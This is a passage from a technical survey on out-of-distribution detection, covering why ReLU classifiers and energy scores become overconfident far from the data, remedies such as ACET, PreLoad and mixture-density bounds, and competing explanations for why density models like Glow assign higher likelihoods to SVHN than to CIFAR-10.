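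Even an energy that defines no density can rank inputs correctly. The sigmoid network that Rocha and colleagues trained on x² levelled off well above its values on the training interval. Used as an energy, it would have an infinite Z, but a detector using it would still flag every distant input. If the network had levelled off below the detector's threshold, the detector would have accepted every distant input. The proof that layer normalisation bounds the output doesn't establish which side of the threshold the output will settle on.

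### Why a classifier's energy tends to fall

The energy score of a plain classifier is especially prone to ranking distant inputs wrongly. Suppose the three logits of a classifier along some ray are 2t, −t and −t:

| t | Energy | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.10 | 33.3% |
| 1 | −2.09 | 90.9% |
| 3 | −6.00 | 99.98% |
| 10 | −20.00 | almost 100% |

The input at t = 10 scores as far more familiar than the one at t = 1 because the log-sum-exp follows the largest logit. Far from the data, the energy therefore falls whenever at least one logit rises, and it can rise only if every logit falls. If the signs of the ten logits' slopes were independent coin flips, all ten logits would fall in only one direction out of 1,024. The slopes of a trained network aren't independent, but a single rising logit is still enough to lower the energy.

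Subtracting 3t from each logit leaves the probabilities and the classification loss unchanged, but the energy now rises to 10 at t = 10. So falling energy can be avoided in principle, but confidence will still grow because it depends on the differences between the logits' slopes.

The energy falls when the input itself becomes large, which is consistent with many out-of-distribution images having high energy at normal brightness.

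### Softmax confidence along a ray

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf) proves that the growing confidence in the table is typical. On the network's final affine piece along the ray, each logit has its own slope. The gaps between the logit with the largest slope and the others grow at a constant rate, so the softmax gives the other classes exponentially small probabilities and the confidence approaches 1.

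The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights on any affine piece, since the difference between their logits would then stay the same however far out the input is. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The theorem holds for almost every direction, except a few in which the two largest slopes are equal. Dividing the logits by a temperature is a common way to make a classifier less confident, but even with a temperature of 1,000, the classifier reaches the same confidence once the input is about 1,000 times farther out.

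Averaging several networks doesn't solve the problem either. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) show that if a single feature of the input, such as one measurement in a patient's record, grows without limit and the logits keep responding to it, the usual measures of uncertainty settle at fixed values. These measures include the entropy of the prediction and the disagreement within an ensemble. For example, if four of five networks become certain of one class and the fifth becomes certain of another, the average confidence levels off at 80% however much further the input moves. That may or may not be low enough to trigger a detector.

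Radial basis function (RBF) networks behave differently. Each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training inputs,

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²),

so all logits go to zero far from the data and every class gets the same probability. Hein and colleagues give an explicit distance. Let α be the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training input is at least

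(1/γ) · log(α / log(1 + Kε)).

With ten classes, α = 100, γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.64 is enough.

An RBF classifier's energy score also levels off far from the data, at −log K, or −2.30 for ten classes. A training input with one logit at 5 and the rest at zero has an energy of −5.06, so a threshold between the two values would flag all distant inputs. Because this energy has an upper limit, it doesn't define a density on unbounded space, but it correctly ranks distant inputs above training inputs like this one.

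### Inside the image box

The theorem assumes unbounded inputs, but valid images have pixel values in a fixed range, usually rescaled to between 0 and 1. To test how far the effect reaches, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of uniform noise by a growing factor until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. After they clipped the results back to the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images for each of four training datasets.

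When a noise image is scaled by a factor of 8.1 and clipped, about 88% of its values exceed the maximum and become 1, which leaves a mostly white picture with dark specks. The theorem doesn't cover such pictures, because they may not lie on the network's outermost affine pieces. But the experiment shows that keeping inputs inside the box doesn't by itself prevent a classifier from making confident mistakes on meaningless images.

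A programming mistake can also give a network values outside the box. Elflein tested this with KMNIST, a dataset of Japanese characters, on a FashionMNIST classifier fine-tuned with the energy loss of Liu and colleagues, using uniform noise as the example outliers. With correctly scaled pixels, the energy score separated the characters from the clothes perfectly, with an AUC-PR of 100%. With pixel values between 0 and 255 instead, AUC-PR fell to 30.69%. This is the lowest possible value for equal numbers of in-distribution and foreign images, so the score ranked every character image as more familiar than every clothing image.

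### Density that rises with the norm

In an EBM that is also a classifier, the classification loss can make the energy decrease far from the data. Elflein and colleagues trained such models with JEM's two-part objective, varied the weight of the classification term, and plotted the unnormalised density against the input's norm (its distance from the origin). At higher classification weights, the density grew exponentially with the norm. Elflein trained the models in the thesis version of the figure with sliced score matching, which constrains the energy only near the data.

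Elflein suggests that a heavy classification term makes the network learn the boundaries between classes at the expense of modeling p(x). A complementary explanation is that classification favors large differences between logits, which make it more likely that at least one logit rises steeply along any given ray.

The thesis concludes that the normalizing constant Z is probably infinite for these models, and also for classifiers with energy fine-tuning. This is right if the growth continues and the inputs are unbounded. If inputs are limited to the box of valid pixel values, Z would be finite, but the ranking would be just as wrong for any input with a large enough norm.

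### Adding a quadratic term

The most direct remedy is to multiply the density by a wide Gaussian, which adds a quadratic term to the energy:

E′(x) = E(x) + ‖x‖²/(2σ²).

A ReLU network's energy can fall at most linearly with distance, so the quadratic term eventually outweighs that fall in every direction. The normalizing constant Z is therefore finite however the network was trained.

A finite Z doesn't guarantee good detection at moderate distances. If the original energy falls as a − bt, the new energy keeps falling until t = bσ² and returns to a only at t = 2bσ². With b = 2, these distances are 2 and 4 for σ = 1, but 200 and 400 for σ = 10. At σ = 10, a detector would therefore accept out-of-distribution inputs over a very long range. A small σ makes the energy start rising closer to the data, but it also changes the energies of the data. Including the quadratic term from the start of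 training lets the network compensate for this change near the data.

The quadratic term works especially well with a bounded network. If the network's output always lies between −M and M and the detector accepts energies up to τ, the detector flags every input farther from the origin than σ√(2(M + τ)). For M = 40, τ = 10 and σ = 1, that distance is 10. But M may be very large for a trained network, even with layer normalisation.

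### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues tried training the classifier to be uncertain about noise, without changing its architecture. Their method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), fills half of each training batch with noise images and penalises the network's highest class probability on them. Half of the noise images start as uniform noise and half as training images with shuffled pixels. The method then blurs both kinds.

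Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) goes a step further. For each noise image, it uses 40 gradient steps to search for the most confident prediction that it can get by changing each pixel by at most 0.3, and it penalises the confidence there. The table gives the average confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10, where 10% is the lowest possible value:

| Test images | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
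|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| SVHN | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

CEDA has low confidence on noise, but small adversarial changes to the noise raise it back to 98.5%. ACET withstands the same attack. Both methods help with images of house numbers, but neither helps with CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training images than noise does. Neither noticeably reduced classification accuracy.

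Neither gives a guarantee for distant inputs, because the network is still a ReLU network and the theorem still applies. With ACET, the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. After clipping, the ACET network trained on SVHN was still overconfident on half of the images.

Energy scores have a further problem because the penalty leaves the overall level of the logits unconstrained. If all ten logits equal 20, each class gets a probability of 10%, which minimizes CEDA's penalty, but the energy is −22.3, so the input is scored as very familiar. A noise penalty reliably fixes the energy only if it acts on the energy itself.

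### An extra class for foreign inputs

Another option is to add a "none of these" class and train it on example outliers. But an ordinary extra class has a logit that is linear along a distant ray, like the others. Far enough along the ray, the class whose logit has the largest slope is predicted, and nothing ensures that this is the extra class.

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, change the formula for the extra logit. Their method, PreLoad, squares each feature G_j(x) in the last hidden layer and adds up the squares with positive weights:

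extra logit = Σ_j w_j · G_j(x)² + constant.

As the features grow, their squares grow faster than every ordinary logit. Rashid and colleagues prove that confidence in an original class cannot approach 1 along a ray, and that in a ReLU network the extra class eventually has the highest probability in almost every direction. The second result depends on at least one feature continuing to grow.

Like the Gaussian factor, PreLoad corrects the energy with a quadratic term. If E(x) is the energy computed from the original logits, the log-odds of PreLoad's extra class are E(x) plus the extra logit, which is the quadratic term. PreLoad computes this term from the features with learned weights, whereas the Gaussian uses the raw input and one fixed width.

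Rashid and colleagues tested classifiers on noise images multiplied by 10,000 and on noise images moved a distance of 10,000 in a random direction. They also used six sets of images within the normal pixel range, including photographs and noise. For CIFAR-10, the FPR95 values (means of five runs) were:

| Method | Scaled noise | Random direction | Valid images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, softmax confidence | 100% | 99.7% | 51.1% |
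| Energy fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 15.6% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 40% | 5.7% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 0% | 6.0% |
| Gaussian mixture on features | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |

The ordinary extra class has standard errors of 20 and 24.5 points on the distant inputs. Five runs would give a standard error of 20 points if one failed completely and the rest had perfect detection, and 24.5 points if two failed completely. We would expect runs to split this way if the outcome depends on which logit happens to have the steepest slope.

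How well a method detects distant inputs is largely separate from how well it detects valid images. Energy fine-tuning accepts every distant input but does fairly well on valid images, while the Gaussian mixture has the reverse pattern. PreLoad does well on both, although its advantage over energy fine-tuning on valid images shrinks when both start from an already trained classifier (12.0% for PreLoad against 15.6%). PreLoad's results on valid images probably come mostly from the example outliers, since the ordinary extra class does equally well there.

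### Pairing a classifier with a mixture density

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, leave the classifier's logits alone and reduce its confidence wherever a simple density model considers the input foreign. They fit one mixture of Gaussians to the training data and another to a broad collection of web images. If r is the ratio of the first density to the second and s is the classifier's probability for some class, the combined probability with K classes is

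(r · s + 1/K) / (r + 1).

When r is large, this is close to the classifier's own answer. When r is close to zero, every class gets 1/K.

Meinke and Hein prove that the combined confidence approaches 1/K in every direction if every Gaussian for the web images is wider than every Gaussian for the training data. During training they force the web-image Gaussians to be at least twice as wide. For example, suppose each mixture has a single Gaussian centred at zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for the training data and 2 for the web images. For a classifier with ten classes that is always certain, the combined confidence is 70% at x = 0, 38% at x = 2 and 10.0% at x = 5. If the widths were swapped, r would grow with distance and the combined confidence would approach 100%.

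They also derived an upper limit on the confidence within a ball around any chosen input. To test this, they found the largest ball around each of 200 noise images in which their CIFAR-10 model's confidence was guaranteed to stay below 11%. They then searched the same balls for images on which other detectors failed. For a network trained with outlier exposure, the search always found an image that the network scored as more familiar than the median CIFAR-10 image. The search never found one for ACET on CIFAR-10, although ACET has no proven limit on its confidence.

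Gaussian mixtures add little on ordinary out-of-distribution images. For models trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC on SVHN was 98.2% when outlier exposure was combined with the mixtures and 98.8% with outlier exposure alone. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) explains that the mixtures are too simple to give guarantees for out-of-distribution images close to the training data.

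### Making every logit fall

Meinke and colleagues replace the mixtures with a second neural network that estimates the probability that an input is in-distribution. It is a ReLU network whose final weights are all negative. The features in its last hidden layer cannot be negative, so each one can only lower the estimated probability. Along any ray on which at least one feature keeps growing, this probability goes to zero and the combined prediction approaches 1/K for each class.

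The second network also provides an upper limit on confidence near out-of-distribution images. Interval bound propagation passes a range of values for each pixel through the network's layers and produces an upper limit u on the estimated probability that any image within those ranges is in-distribution. With K classes, the combined confidence is then at most 1/K + u(K − 1)/K, or 19% for K = 10 and u = 0.1. Keeping the two networks separate avoids the loss of accuracy in an earlier method, which applied such limits to the classifier itself and reached only 91% on CIFAR-10.

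Elflein applied the negative final weights directly to an EBM with class logits. Every logit falls as the features grow, so the energy rises. Elflein proves this for every ray on which the features don't become constant. If they become constant along some ray, the energy levels off there and the normalizing constant Z is infinite on unbounded space. In the experiments, the density decreased with the norm at every classification weight Elflein tried.

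The change also improved detection. The table compares EBMs that Elflein trained using sliced score matching and class labels with the same kind of model trained without labels. The artificial inputs include noise, flat-colour images and images with unscaled pixels.

| Training data and foreign inputs | Change in AUC-PR, ordinary final weights | Change in AUC-PR, negative final weights |
|---|---|---|
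| CIFAR-10, artificial | −27.9% | +48.3% |
| FashionMNIST, artificial | −20.3% | +78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, natural images | +7.3% | +41.0% |
| FashionMNIST, natural images | +50.6% | +50.5% |

The gains on artificial inputs fit the theory, since many of these inputs lie far from the data. But the gain on natural images for CIFAR-10 does not fit it, because those photographs have the same pixel range as the training images. Elflein suspects that the negative weights also regularise training in some way, but did not test this.

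## Why do density models rate some foreign data above their own?

Density models of images can give foreign images a higher density than the images they were trained on, even when the foreign images have ordinary brightness and contrast. Nalisnick and colleagues documented this failure in 2018, and researchers have since offered several competing explanations. Most of these explanations imply a fix, and how well the fix works is part of the evidence for the explanation.

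### House numbers under a CIFAR-10 model

Nalisnick and colleagues trained the normalising flow Glow on several datasets and measured its likelihoods in bits per dimension. Bits per dimension is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so lower numbers mean higher likelihoods. It is roughly the number of bits per value that an ideal compressor built from the model would use.

| Glow trained on | Test images | Bits per dimension |
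|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

The flow trained on CIFAR-10 uses about 10,641 bits to encode a CIFAR-10 test image, which has 3,072 values, and 7,339 bits to encode an image of a house number. The 3,302-bit difference means the density of a typical house-number image is higher by a factor of about 10⁹⁹⁴. For images of clothes and digits, which have 784 values each, the difference is 882 bits.

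Nearly the whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods is shifted upwards, so a few odd images do not explain the averages. A Glow trained on the faces in CelebA also assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers, and one trained on ImageNet rated SVHN higher by a wide margin and both CIFAR datasets higher by a small one. PixelCNN and a VAE also rated the foreign data higher on the two main pairs, although they compute their likelihoods in very different ways. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glows hardly changed the result. SVHN had higher likelihoods throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped either.

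The failure occurs in only one direction within each pair of datasets. A Glow trained on SVHN correctly gives CIFAR-10 lower likelihoods, and one trained on MNIST does the same for FashionMNIST. In both pairs, the simpler dataset gets the higher likelihoods whichever one the model was trained on. A uniform grey image, which is simpler still, gets an even higher likelihood from the CIFAR-10 model, at only 0.589 bits per dimension. Yet samples from that model never look like SVHN's house numbers. A good explanation has to account for both why the failure occurs in only one direction and why the model doesn't generate such images.

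### Smaller variance, higher density

A flow's log-likelihood is the log-density of the transformed image plus a correction for stretching. House numbers from SVHN scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 images on the log-density, as hoped, but the correction raised their scores more, giving them a higher likelihood overall. To test whether the correction caused this, Nalisnick and colleagues built a constant-volume Glow, in which the correction is the same for every image. This model still assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CIFAR-10.

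They then approximated the log-density by a quadratic around the average image, which is similar for the two datasets. If pixels are uncorrelated, the foreign data's average advantage is

½ · Σᵢ cᵢ · (foreign variance of pixel i − training variance of pixel i),

where cᵢ is the curvature of the log-density along pixel i. The density has a peak at the centre, so the curvature is negative and data with a smaller variance get a higher likelihood. SVHN does have the smaller variance. Summed over all positions, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, its variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, as Nalisnick and colleagues put it. As a check, they moved the pixels of both datasets towards mid-grey, which reduces the variance, and the likelihoods rose.

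They conclude that the preference for SVHN would persist whatever the weights of the constant-volume flow. The approximation is too crude to support this conclusion, because it ignores both how the flow's translations depend on the image and the correlations between pixels, which are very strong in photographs.

Correlations can produce the same effect when the variances are equal. Take two neighbouring pixels that each have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9 in the training data and 0.99 in smoother foreign data. Under a Gaussian fitted to the training data, the foreign pairs average a log-density 0.43 nats higher than the training pairs, because their two pixels usually differ by less. For an image made up of 1,536 independent pairs, the advantage adds up to about 655 nats, or 945 bits.

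### High density with almost no probability

The typical set of a distribution is the region where nearly all its samples fall, and it need not contain the point of highest density. For example, the density of a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions peaks at the origin, but nearly all samples lie at a distance of between 53 and 58 from it. The squared distance of a sample from the origin is a sum of 3,072 terms that average 1, so the distance is close to √3072, or about 55. The density at the origin is about e¹⁵³⁶, or 10⁶⁶⁷, times the density at a typical sample.

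Samples almost never fall near the origin because there is so little space there. Halving the distance from 55.4 multiplies the density by about 10⁵⁰⁰, but a ball of half the radius has only 2⁻³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻⁹²⁵, of the volume. A uniform grey image would be like the origin, with the highest density and practically no chance of being sampled.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that house numbers are in a similar position under a CIFAR-10 model. Their test flags likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. For a batch of M inputs, it computes

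|average of −log p(x) over the batch − average of −log p(x) over the training data|

and flags the whole batch if the result is larger than for 99% of batches drawn from held-out training-like data. For the CIFAR-10 Glow, the test caught 42% of SVHN batches with two images each and all batches with ten, with false alarms on about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. For the FashionMNIST Glow, it caught 14% of MNIST batches of two and again all batches of ten.

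Larger batches help only when the likelihoods shift, because averaging reduces random variation but leaves the shift unchanged. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST gave NotMNIST letters almost the same likelihoods as clothes, and the test flagged only 1% of the letter batches even with 25 images each. A Glow trained on CelebA had the same problem with CIFAR images. The test also needs all the images in a batch to come from one source, whereas a deployed classifier usually has to judge each input by itself.

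Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, tried the two-sided test on single images. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.083 to 0.845. But on CelebA it lowered the AUROC from 0.621 to 0.458, which is worse than chance. (Their comparison with other methods lists AUROCs of 0.42 and 0.14 for the 2019 typicality test, but these are the shares of two-image batches that it caught.)

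*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) also starts from the mismatch between the typical set and the region of highest density. Its test applies a transformation that turns training images into white noise, and flags any image that does not come out as white noise. The test uses more information than the likelihood alone, so it could in principle catch foreign images with ordinary likelihoods.

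Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, dispute the whole account. One objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time and we toss it 100 times. A typical sequence has about 75 heads, but the all-heads sequence is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75. If we remove one typical sequence from the typical set and add the all-heads sequence, the new set is the same size and has a higher total probability. So we can't justify choosing the typical set, which excludes the all-heads sequence, on the grounds that it is small and highly probable.

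Zhang and colleagues also object that the account requires house numbers to have positive density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution. In that case, no detector could separate the two datasets perfectly, which they find implausible. This objection is less persuasive, because the unavoidable error could be too small to notice.

### Images that compress well

Serrà and colleagues argue that the likelihood mostly measures how simple an image is. They ranked twelve datasets by their likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10. Flat-colour images came first, followed by drawings, digits and clothes on black backgrounds, and random noise came last. To vary only the complexity, they replaced each block of pixels in noise images with its average colour. The likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew from single pixels to the whole image.

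They measured an image's complexity by its size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and the compressor. For FashionMNIST it was between −0.75 and −0.78. Compressed size alone, used as a detection score, had an AUROC of 0.077 on SVHN, almost the same as Glow's 0.083.

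The obvious repair is to subtract the compressed size L(x), also in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x)/d − L(x),

where d is the number of pixel values. A high S means that a general-purpose compressor encodes the image well compared with the trained model, which suggests that the image is foreign. A compressor that needs b bits for an image implicitly gives it a probability of 2⁻ᵇ, so S compares the likelihoods of two models. The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, using the FLIF compressor:

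| Other images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction works on single images and needs no foreign examples. Its results for Glow are somewhat inflated, though, because Serrà and colleagues compared the other images with CIFAR-10's training images. The last row would ideally be 0.5, since CIFAR-10 test images aren't foreign. Glow's score there is 0.618, so it partly separates training images from test images, which probably accounts for some of its 0.736 on CIFAR-100. PixelCNN++ has almost no such bias, and its corrected score on CIFAR-100 is barely better than chance.

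Detection also depends on the compressor. For Glow, the AUROC on SVHN was 0.787 with PNG and 0.974 with JPEG2000. But for a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC on MNIST was 0.493 with JPEG2000 and 0.997 with FLIF. A user without foreign examples could not know which compressor to choose.

Newer density models have the same bias. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity strongly affects diffusion models' likelihoods, especially the part that comes from low noise levels, and proposed a likelihood ratio that corrects for complexity.

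### The entropy of the foreign data

The link with compression follows from a standard identity. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, write the average log-likelihood of data from a distribution Q under a model P as

average of log p(x) over Q = −KL(Q‖P) − H(Q).

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly P describes Q and is zero only if they match. H(Q) is the entropy of Q, the average code length under a perfect model of Q. The model therefore rates foreign data above its own whenever the foreign data's entropy is low enough to make up for the poor match.

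In the Glow results, the flow trained on SVHN needs 2.057 bits per dimension to encode house numbers. No model can average fewer bits than the entropy, so the entropy of SVHN is at most about 2.057. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 needs 2.389 bits per dimension for the same images, so its divergence from SVHN is at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. The CIFAR-10 flow is a much worse model of house numbers than the SVHN flow, but house numbers are so easy to encode that it still needs fewer bits for them, on average, than for CIFAR-10 images.

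This also explains why typicality tests miss some foreign data. They compare the total −log p(x) with its usual value for the training data, and a lower entropy and a larger divergence can add up to the same total.

Subtracting the log-likelihood of a reference model R removes the problem on average, because the entropy appears in both terms and cancels:

average of log p(x) − log r(x) over Q = KL(Q‖R) − KL(Q‖P).

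The ratio is low when the reference R describes the foreign data much better than P does. But if R also describes the foreign data badly, the ratio may fail to flag them.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that entropy may not be the full explanation. If the model were perfect and CIFAR-10 images never overlapped with house numbers, KL(Q‖P) would be infinite and the average log-likelihood of house numbers would be minus infinity. The measured values are far from that, so they think poor fit may also contribute.

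### Background pixels and likelihood ratios

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu et al., 2019) attributes the failure to background statistics. The paper treats an image as a background plus an object and assumes for simplicity that the two are independent, so p(x) = p(background) · p(object). In a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, an image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels. Black pixels surrounded by other black pixels are easy to predict, and digits have more black background than clothes, so the model gives digits higher likelihoods.

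To cancel the background term, Ren and colleagues train two models of the same kind:

1. Train the main model on the ordinary data.
2. Replace a random share of the pixel values in each training image, usually 10% to 20%. This destroys most of the object but leaves the general statistics of the background.
3. Train the background model on these damaged images.
4. Score a new image by log p(x) − log p₀(x), where p₀ is the background model's density, and flag low values.

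The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 on MNIST for a model trained on FashionMNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.930 on SVHN for a model trained on CIFAR-10. It works on single inputs, but Ren and colleagues chose its settings using other foreign data, NotMNIST in the first case and grey versions of CIFAR-10 images in the second.

They also tested the ratio on a more realistic problem, recognising DNA from unknown bacteria. The training data came from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the foreign test data from 60 classes discovered after 2016. Each input was a fragment of 250 DNA letters. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, which differs between groups of bacteria but carries little information about the patterns that identify them. The ratio was less sensitive to that share and raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755. This was better than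 an ensemble of 20 classifiers (0.695) but well below the results on images.

One can also estimate the ratio directly, as in noise-contrastive estimation, by training a classifier to tell ordinary inputs from damaged ones. Ren and colleagues included such a classifier among their baselines. Its AUROC on MNIST was 0.455, compared with 0.994 for the ratio of two density models. On the bacteria it scored 0.635, hardly better than the plain likelihood.

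Both methods estimate the same ratio, so their results on digits differ because they extrapolate differently. The classifier only has to detect stray pixels, and a clean digit has none, so the classifier can easily classify it as an undamaged image of clothing.

Damaged images are generally a risky substitute for real foreign data. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* that methods trained with damaged images fail on some foreign datasets.

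No reference model works for all foreign data, because the best likelihood ratio depends on the density q of that data. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, thresholding p(x)/q(x) catches as many foreign inputs as possible at any given rate of false alarms. Zhang and colleagues also prove that any score computed from a single input is no better than chance against some foreign distributions. For example, take samples from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and move each one onto the diagonal without changing its distance from the origin. The change would be obvious in a plot, but neither a likelihood threshold nor a typicality test can detect it, because every sample keeps its density.

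### Local patterns that all images share

Entropy and complexity explain why simple images can have high densities, but not why a model trained only on animals and vehicles describes house numbers so well. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) shows that flows mostly learn local correlations between pixels and transformations of images that are not specific to the training data. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours in photographs of both horses and house numbers, so a flow that has learned to predict a pixel from its neighbours can do so for either. It does even better on house numbers because those images are smoother.

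Their fix changes the flow's coupling layers, which use one part of the image to predict how to transform the rest. The changed layers improve detection by pushing the flow to learn the overall structure of its training images. Zhang and colleagues report that the change also worsens the likelihoods, and another group found the same when they replaced Glow's convolutional layers with fully connected ones. A design that models images well in general can therefore be bad at detecting foreign ones.

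### Errors that training hardly punishes

Zhang and colleagues argue that the models misestimate the density of foreign images. They consider it reasonable to assume that the true CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce an image of a house number. The true density of such images would then be zero, and any positive density a model assigns them would be an estimation error. They admit that nobody can test this assumption.

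An error of this kind can be large for the density of each foreign image and still have almost no effect on training. In their example, the true distribution is uniform over a million items, and there are 10,000 foreign items. A model moves 1% of the probability from the true items to the foreign ones:

- Each true item now has a probability of 0.99 in a million.
- Each foreign item has a probability of 0.01/10,000, or one in a million, which is slightly higher.
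- The average log-likelihood of the true items falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255.

Moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to give each of 100 foreign items a high probability, and it lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.0001. The smaller the foreign set, the less the log-likelihood has to fall.

The same calculation shows that training barely penalizes Glow for putting probability on house numbers. If a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 put 1% of its probability on them, removing it would shorten the code for each CIFAR-10 image by about 0.015 bits out of 10,641. Even though the model gives house numbers a much higher density, it may almost never generate them, because they could occupy far less volume. If their region were half as wide as the region of CIFAR-10 images in each of the 3,072 dimensions, it would have 10⁻⁹²⁵ of the volume.

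Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to lower the density of foreign images directly, and Zhang and colleagues did the same with PixelCNN++. Both succeeded, and in the PixelCNN++ experiment the likelihoods of the training distribution stayed high. These models can therefore represent a density that ranks those foreign images correctly, but ordinary maximum likelihood training doesn't produce it. Like outlier exposure, this fix has the drawback that one must know roughly what foreign data to expect.

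Zhang and colleagues also offer a different explanation for why typicality tests work. If a model tends to give foreign images densities that are too high, a test that flags unusually high densities corrects for that error, whether or not the typical set matters.

### Fewer directions of variation

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains the small volume through the number of directions in which images can vary. An image is a point in thousands of dimensions, but most small changes to it produce noise rather than another natural image. An image's local intrinsic dimension is the number of directions that lead to other likely images, and it is lower for simple images than for complex ones.

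Suppose, for example, that 99% of a three-dimensional model's samples form a thin sheet, with a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 0.001 in the third. The other 1% form a needle, with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in the other two. The peak density of each is proportional to its share of the samples divided by the product of its standard deviations. This gives 990 for the sheet and 10,000 for the needle, so the needle has about ten times the density with about one hundredth of the samples. In a higher-dimensional space, if the needle had 100 fewer wide directions than the sheet, it could have a 10⁻²⁰⁰ share of the samples and still be 10¹⁰⁰ times as dense.

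Density models overrate simple foreign datasets rather than complex ones because a simple dataset fills so little space that it can have a high density and almost no total probability. A complex dataset fills more space, so a high density there would give it a lot of probability, and foreign images would appear among the model's samples.

For a flow, Kamkari and colleagues estimate the dimension from the map that turns Gaussian noise into images. At a given image, they count the directions in which a small change to the noise moves the image by more than a threshold, which they set using only training data. The detector then flags an image if its density is low, or if its density is high but its dimension is low. The table compares AUROCs for scores computed from the same flows:

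| Score | FashionMNIST, MNIST foreign | CIFAR-10, SVHN foreign | CIFAR-10, CelebA foreign | SVHN, CIFAR-10 foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 |
| Complexity correction | 0.939 | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 |
| Likelihood ratio (Ren and colleagues) | 0.666 | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 |
| Density and dimension | 0.951 | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 |

In the last column, the plain likelihood already works, and both older repairs make detection worse. The complexity correction lowers the score of images that are hard to compress, which here are the foreign ones. The likelihood ratio also does much worse on flows than it did on PixelCNN++, with 0.299 on SVHN instead of 0.930, so its success in 2019 doesn't carry over to every density model.

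The last row somewhat overstates how well the detector performs. A detector with two thresholds doesn't have a single ROC curve, so Kamkari and colleagues use the foreign data to find the best pair of thresholds for each rate of false alarms. The combined score can then never do worse than the likelihood alone, because the dimension threshold can be switched off, which explains the tie in the last column. The improvement from 0.063 to 0.936 is much too large to dismiss for this reason, but a user who had to fix both thresholds in advance would probably do less well. On CelebA, even the best thresholds give only 0.655.

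The method also works on diffusion models, where it raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.064 to 0.944 for a model trained on CIFAR-10. Kamkari and colleagues have no version for energy-based models such as JEM, whose density is less inflated on SVHN's house numbers.

### Which explanation has the most support

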